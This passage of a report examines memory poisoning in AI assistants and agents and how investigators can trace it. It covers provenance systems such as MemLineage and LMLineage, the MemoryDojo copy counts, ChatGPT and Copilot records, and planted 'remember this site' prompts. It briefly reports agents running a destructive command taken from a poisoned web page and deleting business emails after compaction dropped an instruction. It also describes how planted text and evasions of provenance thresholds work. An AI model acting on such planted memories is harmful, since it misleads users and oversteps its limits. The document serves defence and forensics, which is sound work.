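Ouyang and Hou's system, MemLineage, combines signatures with a record of what each entry came from. They designed it to stop harmful actions as they happen, but an investigator could use the same records afterwards.

Every permitted writer, such as the user or the agent, signs entries with its own key. When the agent retrieves an entry, the software checks the signature and discards the entry if the check fails. The signature covers the trust level and the parents as well as the text, so somebody without the key cannot relabel an external entry as trusted. Signing might not stop an attack like Cisco's MemoryTrap, in which a script ran with the user's permissions, because such a script might be able to read the keys. Ouyang and Hou assume that the keys and the computer are secure.

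The software also adds each entry to a Merkle log, a structure that makes later changes detectable. With eight entries, it works like this:

1. The software computes a hash for each entry.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four new hashes.
3. It repeats this to get two hashes and then one, called the root.

Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of entry 4, the hash of the pair 1–2 and the hash of the group 5–8. Anyone can combine these hashes with the hash of entry 3 and compare the result with the root, without seeing the other seven entries.

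Nobody can remove an entry from the log without leaving a trace. To delete a memory, the software adds a marker with the entry's identifier and the reason for deletion, and the old hash stays in place. In Rehberger's tests on ChatGPT, a simple injection could delete all of a user's memories. With a Merkle log, the investigator would at least see that the deletions had happened. But the log contains only hashes, so recovering the text would still require a backup.

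The log also doesn't protect against anyone who can replace its root. MemLineage keeps the root on the computer that runs the agent, so whoever controls that computer could rebuild the whole log with a new root. Detecting this requires a copy of the original root that was stored elsewhere before the incident. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found few reports of records that reveal tampering.

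Speed could become a problem in large stores. Producing a proof took 0.016 milliseconds with 16 log entries and 0.3 milliseconds with 256. Ouyang and Hou describe this growth in time as logarithmic, but it looks closer to linear, since the time rose 18-fold while the log grew 16-fold. At that rate, a proof for a log of a million entries would take more than a second.

### Passing distrust from parent to child

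MemLineage treats an entry as a parent if it was in the model's context when the agent wrote the new entry. Each link from parent to child has a weight w between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the parent influenced the child. Each entry has a trust level, where 0 means trusted, 1 derived from trusted material, 2 derived from untrusted material and 3 external. The level of a new entry c is

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : p is a parent of c and w(p, c) > τ },

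where τ is a threshold set by the operator. So a new entry is as untrusted as the worst of its strongly linked parents.

In the invoice example, the supplier's document has level 3. If its link to the note has a weight of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.3, the note also gets level 3. The overview does too if its link to the note is strong enough. When the assistant tries to pay the account in the overview, the software can refuse, ask the user, or replace the account number with one from a trusted source.

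Ouyang and Hou prove that distrust reaches the end of any chain in which every link is above the threshold. The proof goes one link at a time. If a parent has level 2 or 3 and its link to a child is above the threshold, the maximum for the child must be at least 2, and the same then holds for the child's children. The weights are not multiplied, so a chain's length alone does not stop distrust from reaching its end.

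The software can set the weights by giving every entry in the context a weight of 1, by asking a second language model to judge each parent's influence, or by using attention weights, as AttnTrace does. Ouyang and Hou leave testing attention weights to later work.

#### Choosing the threshold

Their main example assumes that a judging model becomes less confident with each step. The first link weighs 0.9, and every later link weighs 0.7 times as much as the one before:

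| Link | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.900 | 0.630 | 0.441 | 0.309 | 0.216 |

The last link is the weakest, so it determines how high the threshold can be. For a chain of three links, any threshold below 0.441 works. For five links, it has to be below 0.216. Ouyang and Hou recommend at most 0.10 for five links because that was the highest value they tested below 0.216. The next value they tested, 0.30, misses the fifth link. On these numbers, 0.20 would also have worked.

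A high threshold makes the software ignore more parents, so it is less strict than it may sound. An operator who tested only one step would see distrust pass at any threshold below 0.9, and might choose a value that fails as soon as the agent summarises its own summary.

The steady decline is an assumption, though. The weights came from a script, and Ouyang and Hou call the pattern realistic without measuring it. The judge compares each entry with its immediate parents, so the fifth link is not necessarily weaker than the first. If every summary repeats the account number exactly, all five links could score 0.9. But one vague summary could score 0.05 at the second step, and a threshold of 0.10 would then fail as well. An operator would have to measure the weights on real summaries before choosing a threshold.

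The rule also has a risky default. If no parent is above the threshold, the software treats the new entry as trusted, so an entry whose origin the judge couldn't determine looks the same as one from the user. Ouyang and Hou suggest that cautious operators could reverse this default and accept more false alarms.

#### Results with scripts and with live models

The main tests used three attacks. In the first, an outsider added entries without a recognised key. In the second, planted records entered under the agent's own key. In the third, the agent summarised hostile text and saved the summary as its own. All three attacks worked when there was no defence. Signatures and the log stopped only the first, while the full system stopped all three.

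These tests ran on a scripted harness, with fixed inputs and no calls to a live model. The results therefore show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would work in practice. The tests of the full system also gave every retrieved entry a weight of 1, so the judge could not miss a parent.

The tests with live models were small. In one, the agent summarised a vendor's document in session 1 and retrieved only the summary in session 2. Without a defence, gpt-5.3-codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials and gpt-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, the counts were 0 of 20 and 0 of 10, though zero in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. A third model, gpt-5.2, never attempted the action, so its trials don't test the defence.

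Ouyang and Hou also ran six payment tasks from AgentDojo with an agent they had set up to trust tool outputs. The attack succeeded in all six without a defence and in none with MemLineage. But AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions, and the researchers supplied the trusted values from the benchmark's answers. The test therefore measures whether MemLineage can block a payment once the trusted data has been identified, which is easier than identifying it.

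None of the experiments measured whether an investigator would reach the right source. With good records, tracing is simple in principle. The investigator follows the recorded links from the harmful entry to its parents, then to their parents, until reaching an external document with a hash, though this depends on the links being correct.

### Recording too many parents or too few

The software can determine with certainty whether an entry was in the context, but it can only estimate whether the entry influenced what the agent wrote. Missing a real influence and reporting a false one are both harmful.

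Marking everything in the context as a parent spreads suspicion quickly. Suppose 1% of a store comes from outsiders and each new entry has five parents chosen at random. The chance that at least one parent is external is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. Once 10% of the store is suspect, the next entry has a 41% chance of having a suspect parent. Real searches are not random, so suspicion would build up fastest around the subjects outsiders write about. An investigator looking at the supplier overview might find thirty possible ancestors, nearly all irrelevant.

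This cost hardly shows in the MemLineage tests. All four harmless scenarios worked normally, but none required a sensitive action based on an entry with both trusted and external parents. A separate test covered 13 sensitive actions where the context mixed trusted and untrusted text. A rule that refused whenever any untrusted text was present blocked all 13. A rule that checked the source of each value, such as the recipient of a payment, allowed nine and still kept out every value from the attacker. This suggests that software should record the origin of important details, such as account numbers, separately from the origin of the whole entry.

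Marking only the likely parents risks losing the source. If a judge recognises 90% of true links and its errors are independent, it will find every link in a five-link chain only 59% of the time. Ouyang and Hou discuss this problem but report no such measurements for a real judge.

The judge they describe also reads at most the first 2,000 bytes of each candidate and considers no more than 20 candidates, so that an attacker can't overwhelm it with text. In the invoice example, however, the forged notice was near the end of the document, where the judge might never see it. The automatic record of parents has a similar gap because it keeps only the latest search results. If the assistant retrieved the forged document, ran another search and then saved the note, the document would not be among the candidates.

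Ouyang and Hou tried three scripted ways of evading their own system: leaving out the parent, lowering its weight to 0.20 with a threshold of 0.30, and using the five-step chain with the same threshold. All three worked against the normal settings. Stricter settings stopped them, but one of those settings, which refused any sensitive action based on an entry without a recorded parent, also blocked a legitimate reminder that the user had saved directly.

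An investigator, unlike a live defence, doesn't have to choose a threshold immediately, so it makes sense to record every entry in the context as a possible parent, store the estimated weights separately, and apply a threshold only when somebody needs one. Too many candidates give the investigator more to read, but a parent that the software never recorded may be impossible to find. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey, where a candidate link means only that one text may have contributed to another.

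The investigator can then test the best candidates by rerunning the step that wrote the entry. If the assistant summarises the same material without the forged document and the account number disappears, the document was necessary for the note. A model may summarise the same text differently each time, so the previous section's cautions about chance apply here too.

### Origins sentence by sentence

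A stored summary often mixes material from several sources, so a link to the whole entry does not show which source supplied the dangerous part. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that assigns origins to individual sentences. It runs alongside OpenClaw and does not need access to the model's internals.

For each sentence the agent writes, the software finds the best-matching passage in each document the agent had read. It then compares the sentence's embedding with those of the passages and chooses the document with the closest match. It attributes the sentence to that document's origins in proportion to the similarity, and the rest to the model's own knowledge. In one recorded session, it attributed one sentence 72% to the user's prompt and 28% to the model, and another 66% to a tool's output and 34% to the model.

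These shares are similarity scores, although they look like probabilities. Hou and colleagues measured how far the scores were from the actual share of correct answers. For the fast method they recommend, the average gap was about 45 percentage points when the task was to identify which source a sentence came from, and about 18 points when the task was only to tell whether it came from the input or from the model.

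The original source's share can also shrink each time the agent rewrites a text. If the similarity is 0.8 at every step, the source's share is only 33% after five rewrites, and the rest is attributed to the model. An investigator who took these shares literally would suspect the model of inventing a claim that came from a forged document.

To test accuracy, the researchers labelled 71 sentences from one model's answers to ten questions in Chinese. Three other models then answered the same questions. The software identified the right type of source (user, web page or model) for 66 to 79% of the sentences in those answers, and for 55 to 63% in longer sessions. These figures are rough because the paper doesn't explain how labels for one model's sentences were applied to another's.

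Hou and colleagues demonstrate incident tracing but give no success rate. In their example, an agent ran a destructive command, and clicking the relevant sentence led to the poisoned part of a web page that had introduced it. They leave security out of scope, including injections that survive compaction. They also did not measure tracing through a memory that an agent had summarised, saved and read again, which is the case that matters for planted memories.

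Similar wording also does not establish influence. The customer numbers in the board report would match the company's database, not the forged policy that caused the leak. Missing text is even harder to trace. Hou and colleagues mention an assistant that deleted business emails after compaction had removed the instruction not to delete anything. Nothing in the output could match the missing instruction, so the investigator would have to compare the summary with the conversation it replaced.

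### Originals that persist and copies that spread

After finding the source, the operator has to remove what came from it. MemoryDojo gives some idea of how much there could be to remove, because Yang and colleagues counted the original poisoned entries separately from copies written in later sessions. They identified the originals by comparing the memory store before and after the session that introduced the planted text.

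The table covers sessions that retrieved any poisoned entry and shows which kind they retrieved. The planted text was optimised for each memory system, and the agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna.

| Memory system | Originals only | Copies only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 37% | 13% | 50% |
| Graphiti | 63% | 18% | 20% |
| Letta | 46% | 1% | 53% |
| Mem0 | 54% | 4% | 42% |
| Memora | 48% | 12% | 40% |

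At least one copy was present in 37 to 63% of these sessions. With ordinary, unoptimised text, the range was 18 to 40%. An operator who deleted only the originals after such a run would leave behind many poisoned entries that the agent was already retrieving. Deleting the originals early would work better because it would prevent some of the copies from being made. Yang and colleagues did not test deletion, so these figures measure only the size of the problem.

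The benchmark may underestimate copying. It leaves retrieved memories out of the record it saves after each session, to avoid saving old entries again. New copies therefore appear only if the agent repeats the planted content or acts on it. An agent that summarises its whole context, including retrieved memories, could make more copies.

An operator who checks only search results could miss even the original entries in Letta, Memora and Graphiti. In one run with Letta, the first session put the same instruction into a passage in the archive and a block of core memory, which the software always loads. The block was still in the context before session 20. Memora can retrieve a poisoned record through a harmless fact linked to it, even if the search itself did not select the record. In a run with Graphiti, the store contained the whole planted text, but the search returned facts that did not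 include it.

A clean-up should therefore begin with the write:

1. Copy the whole store as evidence.
2. List every entry that the write created or changed.
3. Follow the parent links forwards to all later entries that depend on them.
4. Rebuild each mixed entry from its remaining parents, and delete entries that have none left.
5. Search for the planted claim in case a link is missing, then replay the harmful request.

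In the invoice example, the operator would delete the note and rebuild the overview with only the phone number. The record of the payment in session 9 also descends from the note, but the payment did happen. Deleting that record would destroy evidence, so it is better to keep it and mark the account as fraudulent. If the software had marked every retrieved entry as a parent, step 3 could produce hundreds of entries, and deleting them all might do more damage than the attack.

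Restoring a backup from before session 1 doesn't require parent links. It removes the note and every memory entry derived from it, but also everything legitimate the assistant learned in the following weeks. The operator could recover some of that legitimate information by reprocessing the later sessions without the forged document, though the model would probably word the new entries differently. Restoring the backup would not correct an account number the assistant had already entered in the accounting software.

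The operator also has to choose the right backup. If only the overview's date is on record, the operator may restore the memory store to its state after session 4, which still includes the note from session 1.

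## What records deployed assistants keep, and who can be held responsible

A company that runs its own agent can keep backups, parent links and full contexts. Most people use an assistant run by someone else, so they can investigate only what the provider lets them see. The methods described so far need the model's context, the old memory store, the same version of the model and a record of the memory being written. ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, each supply some of these.

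### ChatGPT's list and its summary

ChatGPT has two kinds of memory. Saved memories are separate statements in a list, which the user can read and delete one at a time. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a second kind, which it now calls improved memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that draws on many conversations to build one picture of the user and revises it as time passes. If a user mentions an upcoming July trip to Singapore, the process updates the memory after the trip to record that the user went there.

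The list of saved memories is more useful to an investigator, but it also has gaps. OpenAI said when it introduced the feature that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". The "Memory updated" notice connects a saved memory to a chat, but an investigator has to find that chat first. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, some plans and platforms also offer a version history for saved memories.

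ChatGPT's improved memory may leave no individual item to inspect. The user sees a prose summary, which OpenAI warns may omit details. AI Toolbox's *How to Manage ChatGPT Memory* (2026), a guide from a company that sells a ChatGPT add-on, describes a summary with a single "Updated" time and no separate rows. A false claim may therefore have no date of its own, and correcting an unrelated detail changes the summary's only date. The background process runs after a conversation ends, so the transcript would probably contain no memory call either.

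ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. If a forged supplier e-mail in a connected mailbox influenced an answer directly, nobody would find it by reading the memory list. Once found, it would be easier to trace than a saved memory, because an e-mail has a sender and a date.

A list called Sources, which can appear below a reply, is the closest thing to R\*, the set of entries retrieved for a request. It may include past chats, saved memories, files and e-mails, and the user can open some of them. OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor behind an answer, so an investigator can't rule out a memory just because it is missing from Sources. A memory that appears there may not have affected the answer. The list also disappears when the user shares the conversation through a link.

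A user can run a rough version of the replay test with temporary chats, which never create or update memories. Before starting one, the user can choose whether it reads existing memories. Asking the same question many times in each mode would show whether memory as a whole affects the answer. However, the mode without memories also leaves out plugins and custom instructions (standing guidance that the user typed in), so a difference could come from those. The memory or the model may also have changed since the incident.

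Organisations on the Enterprise and Edu plans can get more records. OpenAI includes memories in the data that Enterprise administrators can obtain through its Compliance API. It also provides append-only logs but keeps them for only 30 days, so a customer who wants them for longer has to download them regularly. In the invoice example, about seven weeks pass between the forged note and the supplier's phone call, so the log of session 1 would be gone unless the company had already saved a copy.

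### Copilot's mailbox folder

Microsoft stores Copilot's memories in a hidden folder of each user's mailbox. An administrator can search and export them with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for collecting evidence in legal cases. Each user has a separate store, so a note saved for the clerk in the invoice example would not reach a colleague.

Microsoft has given conflicting accounts of whether Copilot logs memory activity. According to its page for administrators, as it stood in May 2026, memory actions create no audit entries. In a post that June, Microsoft (2026) announced that Copilot records memory updates and that security staff can search for them as MemoryUpdated events. The post is newer, so it probably reflects a change in the product, but an investigator should check that the events appear.

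According to Microsoft, Copilot's ordinary audit records contain the user, the time, references to the files and e-mails that Copilot opened, and fields for the model's name and version. They leave out the wording of prompts and replies. An investigator has to retrieve that text from the user's mailbox, according to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a guide on Microsoft's security blog. Purview eDiscovery can also collect the files that a reply refers to.

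With these records, the investigator could find the event that logged the creation of the note in the hidden folder. The audit record from the same minutes should then identify the supplier's document, and eDiscovery should supply the conversation. The match in time shows only that Copilot read the document shortly before the memory changed. The investigator can settle whether the document was the source by looking for the account number in it. Microsoft keeps these logs for 180 days by default, well over the seven weeks in this case.

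The later payment is harder to explain. The audit fields that Microsoft listed in November 2025 do not include the memories Copilot used for an answer. In its June post, Microsoft describes a goal of tracing from the source, through the memory, to later interactions. It also says security teams need to know what changed, when, why and from where, but the time is the only one of these that Microsoft clearly provides.

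| What an investigator wants to see | ChatGPT, saved memories | ChatGPT, improved memory | Copilot, saved memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each memory | Yes, in a list | Only a summary, which may omit details | Yes, for users and administrators |
| Time of the write | From the notice in the chat | One time for the whole summary | An audit event, since June 2026 at the latest |
| Original conversation | By finding the notice | No link in the summary; Sources may list a chat | By matching times |
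| Earlier versions | On some plans | None described | Planned for September 2026 |
| Memories used for an answer | Sources, possibly incomplete | Sources, possibly incomplete | Not among the listed audit fields |

Neither provider gives users the complete context of an answer or the model's weights. Outside investigators could still run AttnTrace on a substitute model, but they would have to guess the parts of the context they couldn't see.

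### Copy first, then delete

In a February report on planted recommendations, Microsoft (2026) advises users to delete suspicious memories and to consider clearing the whole memory if they have clicked on questionable links. Deleting memories may stop the harm, but it also destroys the entry an investigator needs to find the source document and replay the task.

OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, but it does not offer users a way to recover the text. Mentions of a deleted memory remain in old chats. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, which is also true of Copilot. A user who deletes old chats can therefore lose the evidence of where a false memory came from while the memory itself remains.

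Copilot treats details it has inferred from chat history differently. Microsoft removes them within seven days after the user has deleted every chat that mentioned them. This is better for privacy but leaves investigators with no record of those details.

Companies facing a legal dispute usually place a hold on an employee's mailbox, which preserves its contents even if the employee deletes them. In May 2026, davidrobbins warned that holds and retention policies did not cover Copilot memories. A company could therefore freeze the clerk's mailbox and still lose the forged note. Microsoft claimed in a June post that memories follow the same retention rules as e-mail, which is hard to reconcile with that warning. In August, Microsoft (2026) still listed retention and earlier versions of memories as in development, with release planned for September. Until a company has tested these features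 on its own system, it should export the memory, the conversation and the audit records before anyone deletes anything.

Providers and operators also have a legal reason not to keep everything. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may keep personal data only for as long as it needs them, and people can often demand that it erase their data. The full context of one payment might include the clerk's e-mails, a customer's address and a dozen unrelated memories, and most of the people mentioned in it have nothing to do with the attack.

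The regulation makes an exception to the right of erasure for data that somebody needs to establish or defend a legal claim. This helps a company justify keeping the context once it knows about the payment, but much less in session 1, when nobody knows the context will matter. The company would struggle to justify storing every context for years in case one turns out to be poisoned.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the short write records for a long time and the full contexts for a few weeks, but to stop deleting contexts as soon as somebody reports harm. If a planted memory lies dormant until its context has been deleted, the investigator could still identify the source document but could no longer check what else the model had read when it wrote the entry. An operator whose agent handles payments may consider that loss too great and keep the contexts longer.

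### Thirty-one companies that named themselves

Investigators who find the document must still work out who wrote the planted text. Microsoft's February report shows that this can be easy when the text is an advertisement. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in e-mail traffic and found 50 different prompts meant to plant favourable memories. They connected the prompts, one of which promoted a security vendor, to 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services.

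The prompts were usually behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". A link to an assistant can contain a prompt, so clicking the button opens the assistant with a request already filled in. The request is to summarize the page and remember the site as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts contained whole paragraphs of marketing copy.

The companies were identifiable because this kind of attack is useless unless the text names the business it promotes. The examples also include the address of the page to summarise, and the buttons were on websites that stood to gain. Anyone who looked at the link could see the full prompt. According to Microsoft, every case involved a real business, and none involved hackers or scammers. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools such as CiteMET, a code package for adding these buttons to a website. Sellers of such tools openly advertise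 them as a way to build a presence in AI memory.

This evidence points to a company but doesn't identify who chose the wording, which may have been an employee, a marketing agency or the developer of a plugin. Somebody could also try to embarrass a competitor by e-mailing links that praise it, although that would hardly explain a button on the competitor's own site.

The assistant's records could lead an investigator to the wrong person. Because the prompt in the link arrives as the user's own message, a write record would list the user as the writer and contain an explicit request to remember the company. Only the click explains how the prompt reached the assistant. Microsoft therefore supplies queries that search e-mails, Teams messages and click records for links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted". Investigators can also look for these links in browser histories and network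 logs. Microsoft's queries cover at most the past 30 days, and search terms such as "future" and "cite" will also match harmless prompts.

Microsoft's report documents attempts to write to assistants' memory but does not count how many succeeded. Microsoft used a fictional website to demonstrate that an assistant could save the site as a trusted source. It cautioned that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer occurred in Copilot. It did not show that the planted text changed the answers anybody later received, and nobody compared the assistants' recommendations with and without the planted entries. The report's story of a finance chief who commits millions because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

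In November 2026, David Kasabji of Conscia told O'Flaherty that security researchers were still the main people demonstrating memory poisoning and that attackers did not yet use it widely. This is compatible with Microsoft's findings if "attackers" means criminals and excludes companies' marketing departments. But Microsoft's method could find only prompts written out in links, so it would have missed an instruction hidden in a document. A user who got bad advice because of such an instruction would probably think the assistant had made a mistake. The small number of known criminal cases is therefore weak evidence that few have occurred.

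### A passage that anyone could have written

The security company Forcepoint has described a case in which it would be much harder to hold anyone responsible. As TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* recounts it, an assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text near the bottom describes ABC Travel Support as the official provider for emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends ABC. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* lists other places where such text could appear, including shared documents, support tickets, e-mail footers and hacked legitimate pages.

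Suppose the passage is on a travel wiki that anyone can edit. The wiki's history may show the account name and time of the edit, and its operator may have the editor's network address. But the account could be disposable, and the address could belong to a hotel. ABC is the obvious suspect because it benefits, but so does any travel agent who earns commission on ABC's bookings, and a rival might want ABC to get the blame. The investigator would also need the version of the page that the assistant read, since the author may have removed the passage afterwards.

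A planted memory that contains a bank account is a better lead than one that contains a recommendation, because the bank knows who opened the account. But criminals often use accounts in other people's names, and a bank will usually give the account holder's details to the police, not to the company that lost the money.

One memory can also involve two unrelated parties. Microsoft points out that once an assistant has learned to trust a site, it may also trust the comments there. If a company plants the memory and a stranger later posts dangerous advice in a comment, the memory leads back to the company, which contributed to the harm without intending it. Idan Habler of Cisco, interviewed by Help Net Security, uses the term "trust laundering" for attacks that mix untrusted data with trusted data, and considers them incredibly hard to trace.

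If the attacker remains unknown, only the parties named in the records can be held responsible. In the invoice example, these are the clerk, the company and the assistant's provider, so a record of who approved the note would be very important. Forcepoint proposes that memory software should store whether a user confirmed each memory, treat payment details as high-risk, and ask the user when a new memory contradicts an old one. The company could then tell whether the clerk had approved the new account number or had never seen it. Approval would not prove that the clerk was careless, because the forged notice may have looked genuine.

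### Guidance and legal duties

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists this technique as AML.T0080, AI Agent Context Poisoning, with a separate entry for memory, AML.T0080.000. Microsoft applied the memory label to the 31 companies' prompts. A shared label helps investigators recognise related incidents. ATLAS also lists logging a model's inputs and outputs as a countermeasure. Such a log would preserve a prompt that came from a button, but a log of only the user's messages would not show which memories the software retrieved later.

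OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, lists memory and context poisoning as ASI06 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Vectorize, which sells agent memory software, says in *OWASP ASI06* (2026) that OWASP added the entry because its older list for language models did not cover attacks on stored memory. OWASP's own advice includes recording where each memory came from and keeping snapshots that the operator can restore. Both practices would help an investigator considerably, but neither OWASP list is binding.

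The EU AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk and support monitoring after it goes on sale. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

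The Act does not mention memory writes or retrieved entries. A regulator could argue that a poisoned memory creates the kind of risk the logs are supposed to reveal, so a hiring assistant must log its memory writes. A provider could reply that a record of each session's inputs and outputs is enough.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An office assistant that pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk even after those dates, so its operator could delete every log of the forged note without breaching Article 12.
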